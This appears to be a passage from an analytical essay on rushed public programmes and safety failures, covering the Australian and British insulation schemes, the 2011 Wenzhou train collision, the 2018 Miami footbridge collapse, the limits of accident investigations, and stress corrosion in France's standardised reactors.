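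Four people died in 1.1 million installations, or about one for every 275,000 homes. The officials' original plan had up to fifteen regions. If the government had started with one of them, covering perhaps 73,000 homes at the same level of risk, there would have been about a three-in-four chance of no deaths there. A regional trial would therefore have protected installers elsewhere only if officials had paid attention to near misses.

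Master Electricians, a trade association, learned in late August 2009 that installers were using foil, after its members took calls about power cutting out in newly insulated homes. SBS News' *Insulation scheme a 'recipe for disaster'* reports that the members found metal staples driven into the electrical wiring. The association told the Royal Commission that it would have advised against foil if asked. The department had consulted insulation makers at length, but it did not consult the electrical industry when it set the competency rules for supervisors.

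On 14 October Matthew Fuller, aged 25, died by electrocution while laying foil insulation in Logan, south of Brisbane (SBS News' *Govt must learn from batts bungle*). Two more installers died by electrocution and one of heat exhaustion. The department tightened its training rules in stages, but the environment minister, Peter Garrett, did not suspend the use of foil until February 2010, nearly four months after Fuller's death. The government ended the whole programme on 19 February.

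### Judging the haste

*Tragic accidents by design*, in The Conversation, quotes Hanger's conclusion that each death "would, and should, not have occurred" under a properly designed programme. He named seven failings rather than blaming a single error. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (Farnsworth, 2014) lists them, including the use of a plainly dangerous product, relaxed training rules and an audit system that was not working properly until after the first death. A Senate committee of the Parliament of Australia had already reported in July 2010 that trying to roll the programme out too quickly was a key factor.

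The lawyer and priest Frank Brennan, quoted in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* (Menadue, 2014), objected that the Royal Commission had neglected the state governments, which were responsible for enforcing workplace safety law. Hanger answered that the national government had been misguided to rely on them. Austin, in *Hanger's HIP royal commission*, called the inquiry politically motivated, since it had begun under the party that replaced Rudd's. That may be so, but the Australian National Audit Office had reached much the same view of the design in 2010, while Rudd's party was still in power and after one of its own ministers had asked for an audit.

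A fairer defence of the programme's speed is that it created an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 jobs in a crisis, and a five-year rollout would have created them more slowly. But the early closure cut many of those jobs short and damaged firms that had been in the trade for years. One businessman had invested in a new mill after Garrett assured him that the scheme would run its full term or until the money ran out. The government had the power to stop the programme but had made no plan for doing so without ruining the people who had relied on it. It later set aside about A$56 million to help the industry.

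### Recalling the insulation

Closing the programme did not remove the risk in homes that had already been insulated, so the government had to send inspectors back to them one at a time, in what amounted to a recall. It planned to inspect about 50,000 homes with foil insulation, where the danger was electrical, and at least 150,000 others, where the main danger was fire. Householders with foil could have it removed or, if an electrician advised it, have a safety switch fitted.

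The Australian National Audit Office put the expected cost of the recall at A$424 million, or 29% of the A$1.45 billion spent on the main phase. The recall would cost around A$2,100 for each of the 200,000 homes in the plan, compared with about A$1,250 for the average installation. The government also assigned more staff and other resources to the recall and closure than it had given the programme at its peak.

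By 1 August 2010 inspectors had visited 25,540 homes with foil insulation and 44,300 others, and had completed repairs in 3,215 of the others. Contractors removed the foil from 544 (36%) of the first 1,526 homes inspected under the permanent foil scheme. Senator Simon Birmingham, speaking for the opposition, said in a television interview that the total had reached about 150,000 inspections by April 2011.

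That month the government decided to end both schemes after completing the inspections it had already promised. CSIRO, the national science agency, had found that 24% of the inspected dwellings did not meet building standards, but that the risk of fire had fallen to a low level. The recall covered less than a fifth of all the homes. According to Pattens' *Home insulation safety plan update*, officials chose these homes by risk, and any other household could request an inspection by telephone.

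### The dispute over the fires

News reports about burning houses did as much as the deaths to turn the public against the programme. Counts of the fires vary with the date and the definition. A Senate committee reported 174 house fires by June 2010, and Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* gives a later total of 224. The Australian National Audit Office's definition of a "fire incident" included insulation that had only charred, smouldered or smoked.

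None of these counts shows whether the programme made fires more likely, because installers had also insulated about sixteen times as many homes as in a normal year.

CSIRO compared homes in which the insulation was at least a year old. Its results, quoted on the politics blog Grog's Gamut (2011), were 2.4 fires a year per 100,000 homes before the programme and 2.5 for homes insulated under it, effectively no difference. But most fires happen soon after installation, often because someone has laid insulation over a hot ceiling light. Scott Steel, an analyst writing for the news site Crikey, used CSIRO's data to compare the first year, which CSIRO had not done.

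Steel had no direct count of fires from newly fitted insulation before 2009, so he estimated the figure by subtraction. Until January 2009, some of the country's insulated homes had new insulation and many had old. By March 2010, all the insulation that predated the programme was at least a year old. He took the drop in the fire rate between the two periods as the contribution of new insulation.

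| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fires a year per 100,000 insulated homes, March 2007 to January 2009 | Average of 23 months | 2.83 |
| The same for insulation that predated the programme, from March 2010 | Average of the later months | 2.06 |
| Part due to new insulation | 2.83 − 2.06, before rounding | 0.76 |
| Fires a year from new insulation | 0.76 × 43.28 (hundred thousand homes) | 33.1 |
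| First-year fires per 100,000 new installations, before the programme | 33.1 ÷ 70,000 × 100,000 | 47.3 |
| First-year fires per 100,000 new installations, during the programme | 154 ÷ 1,108,151 × 100,000 | 13.9 |

On these figures, insulation fitted under the programme was less than a third as likely to catch fire in its first year as insulation fitted earlier. At the earlier rate, 1.1 million installations would have caused about 520 fires instead of 154.

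The figure of 13.9 is one count divided by another and is fairly reliable. The figure of 47.3 is much less reliable because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. Steel assumed that old insulation caught fire equally often in both periods. If for some unrelated reason it had caused 23 fewer fires a year in the second period, out of more than four million homes, the programme's advantage would disappear. The second period also covered only March to December 2010, so any seasonal pattern in fires would distort the comparison.

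Birmingham objected that CSIRO's low figure for the programme came only after inspectors had visited 150,000 homes. This objection is reasonable for the long-term rate but matters less for the first year, because 43% of the programme's fires happened within about ten days of installation, probably before an inspector had visited. The data give no good reason to think that the programme raised the risk of fire per home, but they do not prove Steel's claim that it made insulation more than three times safer.

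The fire rates measure danger to a house after the work is finished, so they also have no bearing on the finding about the installers, who died from electric shock and heat while doing the work. Comparing death rates could not settle the matter either. At one death per 275,000 installations, the old industry would have averaged about four years between deaths, so even several years without one would not show that it had been safer. Hanger's finding does not depend on such a comparison. He found that the government had allowed a known hazard into the programme and removed the safeguards against it, and that the four men would otherwise have lived.

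### Two and a half years without an alarm in Britain

Britain's insulation failure came to light in a much longer-running scheme, the Energy Company Obligation. Since 2013 the government has used it to make larger energy suppliers pay for home improvements, mostly for poorer households, and the suppliers recover the cost through customers' bills. The fourth version, ECO4, began in April 2022. The Great British Insulation Scheme, which works similarly but is open to more households, followed in March 2023. By March 2025 the two schemes had paid for work in 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion.

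The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (October 2025) reported on inspections of a random sample of 758 homes. Of those with external wall insulation, 98% had major problems that needed repair. In 6%, the problems posed an immediate danger to health or safety, for example from exposed live cables or a gas boiler without enough ventilation. Another 92% had faults that would stop the insulation working properly, often by letting in rain that causes damp and mould. Of the homes with internal wall insulation, 29% had major problems, including 2% with an immediate danger. If the same rates applied to all the homes finished before mid-January 2025, 22,000 to 23,000 had faulty external insulation and 9,000 to 13,000 had faulty internal insulation.

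The sample may have been biased, because about 40% of the 1,186 households the inspectors reached refused entry, and people who already suspected a fault may have been more willing to let them in. The fault rate also depends on the standard used. Certification bodies, the firms that approve installers, did their own 4,703 audits of external insulation and found major faults in only about half, though even that would be a very poor result. They may have been checking the insulation by itself, whereas the government's inspectors looked at its effect on the whole house, including ventilation.

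Unlike Australia in 2009, Britain already had an elaborate system for preventing bad work, which the government had created in July 2021 after a 2016 review of earlier failures. A national body accredited the certification bodies, which certified the installers. A separate coordinator oversaw each project. TrustMark, a private not-for-profit company, kept the records and audited a sample of projects. Yet officials learned that faults were widespread only when TrustMark told them in October 2024, two and a half years after ECO4 began.

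The National Audit Office found several reasons for the silence:

- Installers often hired or even employed the coordinators who were supposed to check their work.
- Certification bodies had to inspect only 3% to 7% of an installer's external wall jobs, depending on its record. An installer could stay near the bottom of that range by under-reporting its jobs or by moving between certification bodies.
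- TrustMark lived mainly on a £45 fee for each registered installation, so it had to build its systems before the income arrived. Its tools for analysing the data were not all working until late 2024, although the number of installations a year had more than tripled since 2022–23.
- The organisations shared little information, and until March 2025 they had no common way to grade how serious a fault was.

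The inspectors were seeing bad work, but nobody put their findings together and acted on them. A larger sample would not have solved this, because inspecting just 3% of the 28,000 external wall jobs would mean 840 visits, more than enough to reveal a fault present in half of them. In November 2022 the energy department recorded a risk that TrustMark might not carry out its checks on time or to the right standard, but it rated this "very unlikely" and decided to tolerate it.

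### Who pays for the British repairs

In Australia the government paid for the recall. In Britain the installer is liable, and if it has gone out of business, the household should be able to claim up to £20,000 under a 25-year guarantee. The British government has said no household should have to pay, but by October 2025 it had not explained what would happen if neither the installer nor the guarantee covered the full bill. Energy suppliers had no specific duty to ensure the quality of the work they funded.

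TrustMark expected most repairs to cost £5,000 to £18,000 for external walls and £250 to £6,000 for internal ones, if they were made before the house was seriously damaged. In the worst case it had seen, damp and rot had raised the cost above £250,000. The government had no estimate of the total repair cost. Multiplying TrustMark's ranges by the estimated number of faulty homes gives roughly £120 million to £480 million.

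By mid-September 2025 installers had fully repaired 2,934 faulty homes, about 9% of the estimated total. Most of the rest had not yet had an inspection that identified the fault, and the government had no timetable for finding them. Auditors had found an immediate danger in 416 homes and asked installers to remove it within 24 hours, but TrustMark had confirmation of removal for only 281, partly because the paperwork lags behind the work. Of the 388 wall insulation installers registered with TrustMark at the end of August, 225 had exceeded the twelve weeks allowed for some repairs. TrustMark feared that some directors would close their companies and start new ones to escape the cost of repairs.

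Certification bodies had also suspended 38 installers for high failure rates by the end of January 2025, and had reinstated 21 of them by September. To be reinstated, an installer had to repair the faults found in an early round of audits, which took place before anyone knew how widespread the problem was.

### How far haste explains the two failures

In both programmes, the household usually paid little or nothing and could not easily judge the result, because the faults were in a roof space or behind a finished wall. Installers earned more by working quickly and cheaply. Only later inspections could have corrected this, but officials in both countries expanded the work without making sure that inspectors could keep up.

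Haste explains much of what went wrong in Australia. The government had good advice on how to start slowly but set it aside to meet a deadline. It heard about the danger of foil insulation months before the first death, and it launched the programme before the audits were ready. More time would probably have helped, but only if officials had used it to restore the training and supervision they had dropped.

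Speed explains less of the failure in Britain. The energy department had nine years of experience with earlier versions of the scheme, and the new protection system started nine months before ECO4 did. Rapid growth put TrustMark under strain, but the same growth with a properly funded auditor might have caused little trouble. The more basic weakness was that responsibility was divided among so many organisations that none took charge of quality. Nobody the National Audit Office interviewed could fully explain how the system was meant to work. Damp can also take years to show, so households did not give the early warning that would follow a power cut or a fire, and the programme, though steadier than Australia's, went on producing faulty work for longer.

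Two other British government schemes, which funded insulation through housing associations and local councils, offer a rough comparison. Auditors using the same fault grades found major problems in 12% of external wall jobs under these schemes, against 98% under ECO4 and the Great British Insulation Scheme. TrustMark's protection system covered all four schemes, and the work took place in overlapping years. The homes and installers may have differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to a single cause. But the government had appointed an agent to oversee schemes of this kind, and the landlords and councils that handled the money had their own reasons to care about the result. Under ECO4, the money came from energy suppliers, which mainly needed the work to count towards their targets.

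## Investigations of the Wenzhou rail collision and the Miami bridge collapse

The insulation programmes did their damage one house at a time, which gave officials many chances to notice, but a single defect on a railway or a bridge can kill dozens of people at once. On the evening of 23 July 2011, the Chinese high-speed train D301 ran into the back of another, D3115, on a viaduct near Wenzhou, a city on the east coast, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Beijing Review (2011) reported 1,072 people aboard D3115 and 558 aboard D301, whose first four coaches fell to the ground. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its investigators' report that December.

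### Lightning, a fuse and a false green signal

A railway can detect trains by running a weak current through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels short the current, and the control equipment treats the section as occupied and holds the signal behind it at red. Engineers normally make such equipment fail-safe, so that a fault also produces a red signal. The LKD2-T1 controller at Wenzhou South station had a flaw that prevented this. Lightning struck the area between 19:27 and 19:34, and a fuse blew in the controller, which kept using its last reading from before the failure, when the track was empty. A signal therefore showed green whether or not a train was on the line.

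According to Railway Gazette, a station technician, Zang Kai, found three faulty signals but missed the fourth, which was falsely showing green. The dispatcher, Zhang Hua, was handling at least ten trains in the storm. He knew about the three faults when he sent D3115 towards Wenzhou South, and told its driver to proceed by sight at under 20 km/h if he met a red light.

In *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, Li, Tang and colleagues used the official report to reconstruct what followed. The damaged signalling stopped D3115 automatically, and its driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. He called the dispatcher six times and the station called him three times, but none of the calls connected. Meanwhile the control centre's display showed the track as clear, and Zhang sent D301 along it as normal. D3115 reappeared on the display only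 when it reached the next section. The dispatchers tried to radio D301's driver, but less than a minute later his train hit D3115 at 99 km/h.

Zhang never told D301's driver about the signal faults. He was working a twelve-hour shift, and in the seven minutes before he dispatched D301 he checked on other stations and dealt with eight other trains. He had also inquired about the track through a train travelling in the opposite direction, which had met no trouble. Li and colleagues think he believed the equipment was fail-safe. If it had been, a clear display would have been good evidence that the track was empty.

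### How the controller entered service

Han (2012) describes how each check that should have caught the flaw in the LKD2-T1 controller failed. The Beijing institute that designed the controller set up no formal development team and never fully assessed or tested it. The institute's parent company, China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation (CRSC), was responsible for integrating the line's signalling but failed to oversee the work. The Ministry of Railways neglected its part in the bidding and inspection, and allowed the controller to be installed at Wenzhou South before testing was complete.

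Another CRSC subsidiary manufactured the equipment, so the designer, manufacturer and integrator all belonged to one group. The main outside check was the ministry, which both regulated and operated the railways, according to Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011). Insisting on more tests would therefore have delayed the ministry's own line. On paper the controller belonged to safety integrity level 4, the strictest grade in railway engineering, but nobody had done the testing to show that it was as reliable as the grade required.

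The line opened in September 2009, and trains ran on it for almost two years before the collision. That record could not have revealed much about the flaw, because a crash required the fuse to fail, a train to stop on the affected section, and another to follow before anyone noticed.

The pace of construction, and in particular the haste in putting equipment into service, probably contributed to the Wenzhou collision. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, note that the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly, and the official report discussed whether rapid building had led to faults in the safety systems. Train speed was not the problem, although Liu Zhijun, the railways minister until February 2011, did favour high speeds. Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?* reports that he is said to have ordered a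 test driver to hold a train at its maximum of 486 km/h while a foreign engineer pleaded with them to slow down. At Wenzhou, D301 was travelling at about a fifth of that speed.

Even that is hard to separate from other causes. Liu lost his post amid a corruption investigation, and the State Council's investigators described chaotic management at the design institute. Either problem could have produced a bad controller even on a slower schedule.

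### The response and the late report

The day after the crash, the new minister, Sheng Guangzu, ordered a two-month safety check of the railways, and on 10 August the State Council decided to lower the speed of high-speed trains. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reported that the ministry also recalled all the flawed equipment and modified the controls on three lines, including one in Hainan, which suggests a shared defect. Yet the official report did not say whether investigators had found similar problems elsewhere, so outsiders could not tell how many stations had been at risk.

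In August the train manufacturer China CNR withdrew 54 trains from the new Beijing–Shanghai line because faults kept stopping them. This was a separate problem, since investigators found that both trains in the Wenzhou collision were in working order. They also cleared both drivers.

The government named a cause months before it published the evidence. Five days after the crash, the new head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau blamed design flaws in the signalling, and Railway Gazette expected the full findings in September. Fox News reported that regulations required publication by 20 November, and that state media criticised the government for missing that date with little explanation. The report was published on 28 December.

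By then many people distrusted the inquiry, partly because railway officials had hastily buried some of the wreckage. The ministry's spokesman told reporters that he believed the explanation for the burial whether or not they did, and he lost his job three weeks later. According to the official report, the railway officials had been following past practice and stopped before burying any vital evidence.

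The State Council held 54 officials responsible. It assigned the main responsibility to Liu and his deputy chief engineer, who had both lost their posts before the crash, and to Ma Cheng, the head of CRSC, who had died of a heart attack in August. Placing the most blame on men who no longer had any power was convenient for those still in office, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

### China's high-speed record after the crash

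Railway construction almost stopped for a time. Investment in railway infrastructure fell from more than 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011, with 400 billion planned for 2012. Safety was only one of the reasons; the ministry was also short of money and struggling to borrow. The government still kept its plan for a national high-speed rail grid. In 2013 it abolished the ministry and separated the regulator from the operator.

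By the end of 2015 the high-speed network had 19,000 km of line, and Li and colleagues report more than 1.1 billion passenger trips. The network reached about 48,000 km by the end of 2024. In those years no reported accident to a high-speed train in service killed a passenger. The most serious reported accident was in June 2022, when a train in Guizhou province hit landslide debris and derailed, killing the driver.

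If passengers made just 1.1 billion trips a year from 2015 to 2024, the total would be 11 billion. Everyone aboard a train faces the same accident, so it is better to count train journeys than passenger trips, which are not independent trials. At a thousand passengers per train, there would have been 11 million train journeys. By the rule of three, the rate of accidents that kill passengers is then below about 1 in 3.7 million journeys. Traffic grew well beyond the 2015 level, so the ceiling is probably lower.

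The calculation relies on official reporting. The State Council's *Regulations on Railway Accident Rescue, Investigation and Handling* (2007), as amended in 2012, put the national railway authority in charge of organising accident investigations. The Ministry of Transport's *Measures for High-Speed Railway Safety Protection* (2020) made the National Railway Administration responsible for supervising safety and the companies responsible for safe operation. The regulator is therefore separate from the operator but may still have to investigate failures of its own supervision.

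A crash that kills passengers is hard to hide because hundreds of people see it and many can record it. A signal that wrongly shows green when no train is approaching could go unnoticed by the public. The record is therefore fairly good evidence about fatal crashes but poor evidence about near misses. Judged by fatal crashes, China did recover from Wenzhou, even while more than doubling its network after 2015. Nobody can say which measure was responsible, because speeds, equipment, investment and the regulator all changed within about two years.

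### A design error and a cut-price check in Miami

On 15 March 2018, the unfinished main span of a footbridge for Florida International University fell onto SW 8th Street, an eight-lane road in Miami that carried about 60,000 vehicles a day. The collapse killed one worker and five people in vehicles and injured ten others. The span was 53 metres long and weighed about 930 tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019) by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, conducted the main inquiry and published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019).

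FIGG designed the bridge and MCM built it. The university hired a third firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, to inspect the work. Florida's transportation department supervised the university, which had no professional engineers on its staff.

Most truss bridges have two parallel steel frames. The Miami bridge had a single row of concrete supports down the middle, and the NTSB could find no other bridge like it. If one support failed, the whole span would fall. The weak point was at the north end, where the last diagonal support met the deck. The weight of the span pushed this diagonal outwards along the deck, and steel bars and friction had to hold it in place.

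FIGG underestimated the push and overestimated the resistance. The actual push was nearly twice what its engineers had calculated. One of their computer models had given larger forces for the joints at both ends of the span, but they used the results of other models. They calculated the resistance with a standard formula, which with the values they chose comes to

resistance = 0.9 × (strength of the steel crossing the joint + force pressing the joint together)

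Engineers often multiply a structure's weight by 1.25 as a safety margin, because weight usually makes failure more likely. In this formula, weight strengthens the joint by pressing the two surfaces together. FIGG therefore overestimated the joint's strength by multiplying the weight by 1.25. The Federal Highway Administration, which checked the design for the NTSB, considered 1.0 the highest justifiable figure and recommended 0.9.

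Florida required an independent firm to verify the design. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had set aside no money for an outside review. When the state insisted, Louis Berger offered to review the design for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000, and Louis Berger lowered its offer to $61,000 and seven weeks for what was officially the same work. Its engineer then checked the design of the completed bridge as a whole, but not the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had initially suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time did not allow it. The firm nevertheless certified that the plans met all the requirements.

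Louis Berger was also unqualified for this kind of bridge. The state had turned down its application in 2013, but a technical error had listed the firm as a qualified reviewer on the state's website, and nobody checked further. Thirty-seven people from the university, the state and other bodies reviewed the plans. The state's own engineers did only a high-level review and relied on the independent check to verify the calculations.

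### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February, workers removed the supports from under the span, which they had cast beside the road. As the span took its own weight for the first time, they heard a loud crack and found that the north joint had split. Four days later, Bolton, Perez sent photographs and asked for special attention to one crack because of its size. FIGG replied that it expected the builder to seal the cracks in that area.

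Contractors moved the span over the road on 10 March and, as planned, loosened the steel rods that had reinforced the end diagonals for the journey. The cracks quickly got worse. On 12 March MCM emailed 16 photographs to FIGG and called some of the cracks "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG answered the next morning that it did not see a safety issue. Engineers generally accept cracks up to about 0.4 millimetres wide in reinforced concrete, and the NTSB found that these were more than 40 times that width.

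The cracks had grown when the rods were loose, so FIGG decided to retighten the rods in the north diagonal. The diagonal met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees. A force *F* along it presses the joint together with a force of *F* sin 32° and pushes it outwards with a force of *F* cos 32°, which is 1.6 times as much. Retightening the rods therefore added more to the force that was already breaking the joint than to the force that might hold it together.

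On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's lead engineer inspected the cracks and then told a meeting of the university, the state, the builder and the inspectors that there was no safety concern. According to the minutes taken by Bolton, Perez, he said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's minutes omit the remark. Bolton, Perez asked for an independent review of the repairs before they began, but learned that preparations for tightening the rods were already under way. FIGG saw no need for a review because it thought the repairs would only return the bridge to an earlier condition. The span collapsed that afternoon, just after the crew tightened the rods.

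Several people at the meeting had the authority, alone or jointly, to close the road or stop the work. The state could close the road, and so could FIGG's lead engineer under Florida's rules. The university could suspend the work, and Bolton, Perez could have acted jointly with the university and the state. Closing lanes was also routine. MCM already had permission to close two westbound lanes whenever it needed to, and the state had allowed a full closure five days earlier so that the span could be moved into place. Yet when the span fell, six of the eight lanes were open, and cars were waiting under it at a red light.

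In Miami everyone had seen the photographs, whereas the Australian officials who received warnings about foil insulation had doubted them or lacked full information. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that each organisation seemed to have assumed the bridge must be safe if the lead engineer approved. He compared the case with the loss of Challenger, the classic example of the normalisation of deviance. When several bodies share the power to stop a project, as they may in AI laboratories too, each can wait for another to act.

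The NTSB recommended that Florida's agreements with local bodies require the immediate closure of a bridge and the road beneath it as soon as anyone detects structural cracks during construction. Both would stay closed until the span's full weight was supported. This rule would have required the road to close while the engineers were still arguing about the cause of the cracks.

### Whether accelerated construction was a cause

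The builders used a method called accelerated bridge construction, in which they cast the span beside the road and then moved it into place in one piece. This avoids months of work above traffic. SW 8th Street reopened on the evening of the move.

The Miami bridge's span was built elsewhere and then moved into place, but the NTSB did not name this method among the causes of the collapse. The joint that failed was designed too weak, and it first cracked before the move, as soon as the span had to carry its own weight. A bridge built in place to the same plans would probably have cracked when workers removed its supports.

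The move may still have worsened the damage. While the transporters carried the span, the force on the cracked joint reversed direction, and it reversed again when the span came to rest on its piers. The NTSB thought this had probably worn down the rough surfaces that helped hold the joint together. The span also twisted beyond the permitted 0.5 degrees, reaching 0.75 degrees for about four minutes. But measurements showed that the span's overall shape had barely changed after the move, and one crack that inspectors photographed before and after had not grown. However, nobody had put strain sensors on the joint that failed.

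Haste did more harm in other parts of the project. The reviewer had three weeks less than it first proposed, and MCM ordered the final tightening as a "rushed request" with one day's notice, too late for the specialist inspector to attend. Accelerated construction did not require the shorter review, the late notice, or keeping the road open under the cracked bridge.

### Accident investigations as evidence

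Investigators can recover emails, test broken parts and question witnesses, so their accounts of what happened and in what order are usually reliable. Their judgements about what people should have noticed are less reliable, because they already know the outcome. FIGG had received an earlier report of cracks, in other parts of the bridge, on 13 February. It replied that they were temporary and would change as the work went on, and the NTSB's explanation of the collapse does not involve them. An engineer who has just dealt with a report of harmless cracks may reasonably be slower to believe the next warning.

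Judging people by the standards that existed at the time helps guard against hindsight bias. FIGG is hard to defend by those standards, because the normal limit for cracks was well known. The dispatcher at Wenzhou is easier to defend, because he had some reason to trust a display that was supposed to be fail-safe.

The number of causes investigators find also depends on their method. Li and colleagues found 112 causal factors behind the Wenzhou collision and proposed 76 countermeasures, far more than an earlier study of the same crash had produced with another method. Such a list can suggest improvements, but it doesn't show which of them would have prevented the crash or how many of the same weaknesses exist on lines where nothing has gone wrong.

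Some investigators have a stake in the result. In 2005 a commuter train derailed at Amagasaki, near Osaka, killing 107 people. A member of the official commission, a former employee of the national railway, later leaked the draft report to the president of the company that ran the train and tried to have it changed in the company's favour. The review that followed, the Fukuchiyama Line review team's *Examination of Misconduct in the JR West Accident Investigation* (2011), concluded that he had not altered the findings. But the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Attachments and Appendices* to the review show that the commission had received only two of the five pages of one safety committee document.

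Even the NTSB was not wholly independent. It let FIGG, MCM and the state transportation department join its inquiry as formal parties, which gave investigators access to their knowledge but also gave them a say in the inquiry. The NTSB also relied for much of the engineering work on the Federal Highway Administration, which had administered the bridge's federal grant and was one of the reviewers of its plans. The NTSB criticised the designer, the builder, the reviewer and the state by name, but not the highway agency. The agency may not have deserved criticism, but a fully independent engineer would have been better placed to judge that.

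American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, which gives witnesses some reason to be candid. China punished 54 officials over the Wenzhou collision, which gave railway staff who read about it more reason to keep quiet about the next fault.

Inquiries start from disasters, and this is their hardest limitation to overcome. If four in five construction projects have tight deadlines, investigators will find a tight deadline behind about four in five collapses even if deadlines do no harm. The Miami bridge was one of only three footbridges that local bodies in Florida built under the same programme between 2014 and 2018, but its collapse doesn't show that a third of such bridges fall down. To learn how much a cheap review adds to the risk, researchers would need to count the cheap reviews of bridges that are still standing, and accident investigators have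 no reason to examine those.

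## Three fast programmes that mostly worked: French reactors, SpaceX rockets and COVID-19 vaccines

Governments rarely hold inquiries into things that went well, so the evidence on fast programmes that worked comes from operating records, regulators' files and published trial results. Anyone who picks programmes because they succeeded will find reasons for the success, whether or not the speed was wise. The French reactors, SpaceX's rockets and the COVID-19 vaccines are still informative because all three had failures and left a record of how quickly people noticed them and what they did next.

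### France's standard reactors

When oil prices soared in 1973, France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil. The following year the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, committed the country to a mass programme of pressurised water reactors, and the state utility, EDF, ordered 16 at once. According to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, the order doubled the number of reactors France had ever ordered and began the fastest nuclear build-out in history. EDF connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, or about one every five months.

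EDF kept up this pace by reusing reactor designs. It built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts from a design that the American company Westinghouse had already developed, then 20 of 1,300 megawatts, and finally four of 1,450 megawatts, known as the N4 series. It made smaller changes within these groups. For example, the twelve later 1,300-megawatt reactors, the P'4 series, have different piping from the eight earlier ones, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*.

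Because the reactors were nearly alike, builders could apply what they learned on one to the next, and when a fault appeared in one, EDF knew where to look in the others. In 1991 a pressure test at the Bugey plant revealed a leak through the lid of a reactor vessel. EDF checked its other reactors, found more cracked lids, and later replaced lids across the fleet.

Economists disagree about how much money this saved. Some find that costs rose as EDF moved to larger and more complex designs, while others find that builders got better at each design as they repeated it. Both could be right if builders could apply only part of what they had learned from one design to the next.

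The 58 reactors had run for roughly 2,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021 without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that gives an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 700 per reactor per year. In a fleet of 56, a risk that high would mean a meltdown about every twelve years, which nobody would tolerate. The operating record is good, but it can't rule out a risk that high, so the case for the reactors' safety has to rest mainly on engineering analysis and inspection.

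The people living near the plants carried most of the risk of an accident, and few had any say in the programme. The government adopted it without a vote in parliament. Protest occasionally stopped a plant, as at Plogoff in Brittany, where a new president cancelled the project in 1981 after years of local resistance.

### Cracks in the newest reactors

In October 2021, during a ten-yearly shutdown of Civaux 1, an N4 reactor, EDF used ultrasound to inspect the pipes of the safety injection system, which would pump cooling water into the reactor if its main circuit leaked. Technicians were looking for thermal fatigue, the cracking caused by repeated heating and cooling. They found signs of damage near two welds, on either side of a bend, in all four of the system's lines (EDF, 2022). The previous inspection, in 2011, had found nothing.

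EDF cut out the damaged sections and sent them to a laboratory, which found stress corrosion, in which cracks grow in metal that is under tension and exposed to a fluid that corrodes it. A reactor has several injection lines so that if one fails, the others can take over, but this gives much less protection when they all have the same fault.

EDF shut down Civaux 2 in November to make the same checks ahead of schedule and found similar damage, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022), a notice from ASN, then France's nuclear regulator. The timeline in ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2022) shows that the other two N4 reactors, at Chooz, stopped on 16 and 18 December, which left the whole series shut down. The laboratory then confirmed stress corrosion at Penly 1, which belongs to the P'4 series, so the problem affected more than one design.

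By May 2022 EDF had 12 reactors out of service for investigation or repair. World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue* lists them as the four N4 reactors, five of 1,300 megawatts and three of 900. Others were closed for ordinary maintenance. *EDF de plus en plus inquiet pour son parc nucléaire* (Pécout, 2022) reported that barely 30 of EDF's 56 reactors were running on the evening of 20 April.

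EDF's French reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, 23% less than the 361 they produced the year before. Corrosion caused much of the drop, though the pandemic had also pushed some maintenance into 2022. The drop came while Europe was losing its supply of Russian gas, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years.

### Deciding which reactors to inspect first

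EDF could not stop all its reactors at once without risking blackouts, and its standard ultrasound was designed to detect a different kind of damage. It began by reviewing old ultrasound signals that inspectors had dismissed as spurious, in case they were cracks. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* reports that EDF used this review to select six reactors for early reinspection, in shutdowns starting by the end of April 2022. Meanwhile, EDF extensively checked reactors that were already shut down and represented its various designs.

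ASN reported that the results suggested the pipes' shape, and the stresses it caused, mattered most. The N4 and P'4 reactors were the most vulnerable. EDF found no stress corrosion at Chinon B3, a 900-megawatt reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2022). On 26 July 2022 ASN approved EDF's plan to inspect the most sensitive pipes first and every reactor by 2025. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues* adds that EDF was developing a new ultrasonic method that could also estimate the depth of cracks.

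This ranking was sensible, but it missed the risk from repaired welds. In early 2023 EDF found a crack up to 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick at Penly 1. The shape of that line had not suggested a high risk, but workers had repaired the weld twice while building the reactor, which had probably left extra stress in the metal. EDF then moved repaired welds up the list. ASN judged EDF's overall response satisfactory for safety and called the episode a reminder of the need for margins.

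Using one standard design doesn't change the average number of reactors a country would have to stop because of a design fault, but it makes a very large shutdown more likely. Suppose each reactor design has a one in ten chance of hiding a fault that would force the owner to stop every reactor of that design. A country with 56 reactors, all of different designs, would have to stop 5.6 on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of having to stop 12 or more. If all 56 shared one design, the average would still be 5.6, but there would be a 10% chance of having to stop all of them.

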